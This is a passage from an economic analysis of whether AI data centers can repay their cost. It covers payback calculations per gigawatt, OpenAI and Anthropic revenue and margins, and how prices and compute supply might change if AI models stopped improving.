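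Suppose a one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion, including chips, and $0.9 billion a year to run. The construction cost is an assumption, but it lies between the roughly $32 billion per gigawatt that Amazon's New Carlisle campus cost and the $50 billion that Huang has given. Suppose also that investors want a return of 10% a year, that the site opens at once, and that it is worth nothing after it has repaid its cost. The yearly income it needs is

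38 × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10^(−*n*)) + 0.9

in billions of dollars, where *n* is the number of years. That comes to $10.9 billion over five years or $8.0 billion over eight.

| Assumptions | Income needed over five years | Income needed over eight years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $38 billion site, steady income | $10.9 billion a year | $8.0 billion a year |
| $50 billion site, steady income | $14.1 billion a year | $10.3 billion a year |
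| $38 billion site, income falls 20% a year | $15.6 billion in the first year | $13.9 billion in the first year |

A longer life helps much less if income keeps falling. Extending it from five years to eight cuts the required income by 27% when income is steady, but only 11% when it falls by a fifth each year.

Writing off the whole site after five years is harsh, since the building should outlast the chips. If the building makes up 35% of the cost, and the owner recovers that share over 20 years and the equipment's share over five, the site needs about $9.0 billion a year. This assumes that the owner can find a use for the building in all 20 years.

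OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion in 2025, and its data-center capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. If capacity grew by a steady amount, it averaged 1.25 gigawatts, and revenue was about $10.5 billion per gigawatt. Revenue at that rate is enough to repay the $38 billion site over eight years and nearly enough over five, before staff and other costs. If capacity grew at a steady percentage rate, the average was lower and revenue was about $11.6 billion per gigawatt.

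Staff and other costs change the result. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that in late 2025 OpenAI spent $1.7 billion on staff, marketing and administration, not counting research, and had $6 billion in revenue. If those costs were the same 28% of revenue all year, they left about $7.5 billion per gigawatt, which is too little even over eight years. OpenAI also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue.

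But only about half of OpenAI's computing served customers. If it had stopped research and found enough customers to fill the other half at the same price, it would have earned about $20 billion per gigawatt. It would need $15.2 billion over five years, or $11.1 billion over eight, to cover the site and the 28% of other costs.

The next table varies the price and how much of the site customers use. It shows revenue in a year, before other costs.

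| Price of computing | Site full | Site three-quarters full | Site half full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as in 2025 | $20 billion | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| 30% lower | $14 billion | $10.5 billion | $7 billion |
| 50% lower | $10 billion | $7.5 billion | $5 billion |

A full site can repay its cost over five years if the price falls by less than 24%, or over eight years if the price falls by less than 44%. The true limits are lower, because a company's salaries don't fall with its prices.

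The price in this table is what customers pay for a fixed amount of computing, which can change very differently from the price of an answer. If the price of an answer halves because each one takes half as much computing, the site can sell twice as many and earn the same revenue, but if it halves because a rival is undercutting the owner, the same site earns half as much.

Newer chips provide some protection against lower prices. A gigawatt of GB200 servers has about 1.4 times as much computing power as OpenAI's average gigawatt did in 2025. A new site with those chips could therefore charge almost 30% less for the same amount of computing and still earn as much per gigawatt.

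### What companies would save if models stopped improving

A complete halt would end the race that makes AI development so expensive. OpenAI's experience with GPT-5 shows how costly that race is.

Sevilla and colleagues examined all of OpenAI's products from August 7 to December 11, 2025, when GPT-5 was its main model. Revenue was about $6 billion and inference cost $4 billion, leaving $2 billion of gross profit. After staff, marketing and administration costs, OpenAI roughly broke even. The central estimate is a loss of 5% of revenue, with a plausible range from a 30% loss to a 10% profit.

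Those costs exclude research and development, on which OpenAI spent about $5 billion in the four months before GPT-5's release, according to the same estimate. At a gross profit of $2 billion every four months, OpenAI would need ten months to earn that back, but GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5 after four. The $5 billion is only a rough measure of what GPT-5 cost to develop, because some of the work also helped later models and some earlier work helped GPT-5.

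If progress stopped, OpenAI could keep selling the same model for years. But selling GPT-5 for longer wouldn't have made it profitable without better margins. If a model's revenue only covers its ordinary running costs, nothing is left to pay for its research, however long it stays on sale.

In the first half of 2026, serving customers cost Anthropic only about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. It still had an operating loss of $693 million, and it probably spent $9.7 billion on research and development. Without that spending, it would have made an operating profit of about $9.0 billion, or 55% of revenue. This is an upper estimate, because some research staff also maintain products that customers use.

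Many more people and businesses could also use existing models. Only a quarter of American businesses use AI, and ChatGPT had close to 900 million weekly users in December 2025, out of about six billion people online. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that advertising to ChatGPT's free users could bring OpenAI $2 billion to $15 billion a year without any new users. Businesses that have put off building products because the models keep changing might be more willing to start.

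### What would happen to prices

Anthropic could keep that profit only if rivals didn't force it to cut prices. Developers now compete partly by releasing better models. If nobody could do that, the followers would catch up and sell very similar models for less. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the base model behind GPT-5 within three months, so catching up might not take long.

A rival with Anthropic's costs could charge 30 cents for work that Anthropic sells for a dollar, spend 15 cents on computing, and keep half its revenue as gross profit. If Anthropic matched that price and its customers bought no more than before, its half-year revenue would fall from $16.3 billion to $4.9 billion. Its costs excluding research would still be $7.3 billion, so its $9.0 billion profit before research spending would become a $2.4 billion loss.

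Customers would probably buy more at the lower price. With a price elasticity of 1.1, close to the preliminary estimate for this market, they would buy 3.8 times as much after a 70% cut. Anthropic's revenue would rise by 13%, and it would make a profit of about $4.4 billion without research. That is half the profit it made before the price cut, and earning it would take almost four times as much computing.

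The extra customers could therefore fill the hyperscalers' data centers without making them good investments, because each dollar spent on computing would bring in far less revenue. Developers earning less from each chip would also be unwilling to pay today's rents when their contracts ended.

If the five largest developers use half to three quarters of their compute for research, stopping all of it could put 19% to 29% of the world's AI compute on the market, based on what they had at the end of 2025. Developers would keep some for testing products and making models cheaper to run, but releasing even part of this compute could end the shortage that now keeps prices up.

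Prices could then fall a long way before anyone shut down a data center. An owner that has already spent $38 billion can't get the money back by turning off the chips. It is better off running them as long as they bring in more than the $0.9 billion a year they cost to run, even though it needs $10.9 billion a year to repay the site over five years. In a glut, many owners could keep their data centers open at prices too low to pay for a new one.

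A halt would also remove one cause of falling prices. On OpenRouter, a given level of quality gets cheaper mainly because better models arrive. Without new models, cheaper and weaker ones would stop catching up with the leaders through improved training, although engineers could still find cheaper ways to run them. Prices of the best models would probably fall fastest while followers caught up, then more slowly.

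Strong competition isn't certain, either. Sevilla and colleagues point out that industries with few sellers often have high profits. Developers could specialize, as Anthropic has done with programming, or sign long contracts that make it inconvenient for businesses to leave. A company with more chips or a better understanding of how to run them might keep a cost advantage for years. But an 85% margin doesn't look safe in a market with several similar models, some of them open for anyone to run.

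The companies' expansion plans are harder to defend than their existing sites. Analysts expect hyperscalers to spend about $1 trillion in 2027. At a 10% cost of capital, that spending has to bring in about $264 billion a year over five years, or $187 billion a year over eight, on top of running costs. The annualized cloud revenue of Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet grew by about $173 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. That growth came while models were improving quickly, and part of it did not come from AI.

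The comparison is imperfect because some of the trillion dollars will pay for warehouses, replacement equipment and long-lasting buildings, and Meta and Alphabet also expect their chips to increase advertising revenue. Even so, if models stopped improving, customers would need to adopt them about as fast as they have adopted improving ones, and they would have to keep up that pace to justify another trillion dollars in 2028. Wider adoption might pay for much of what the companies have already built, but budgets can probably keep growing only if models improve.
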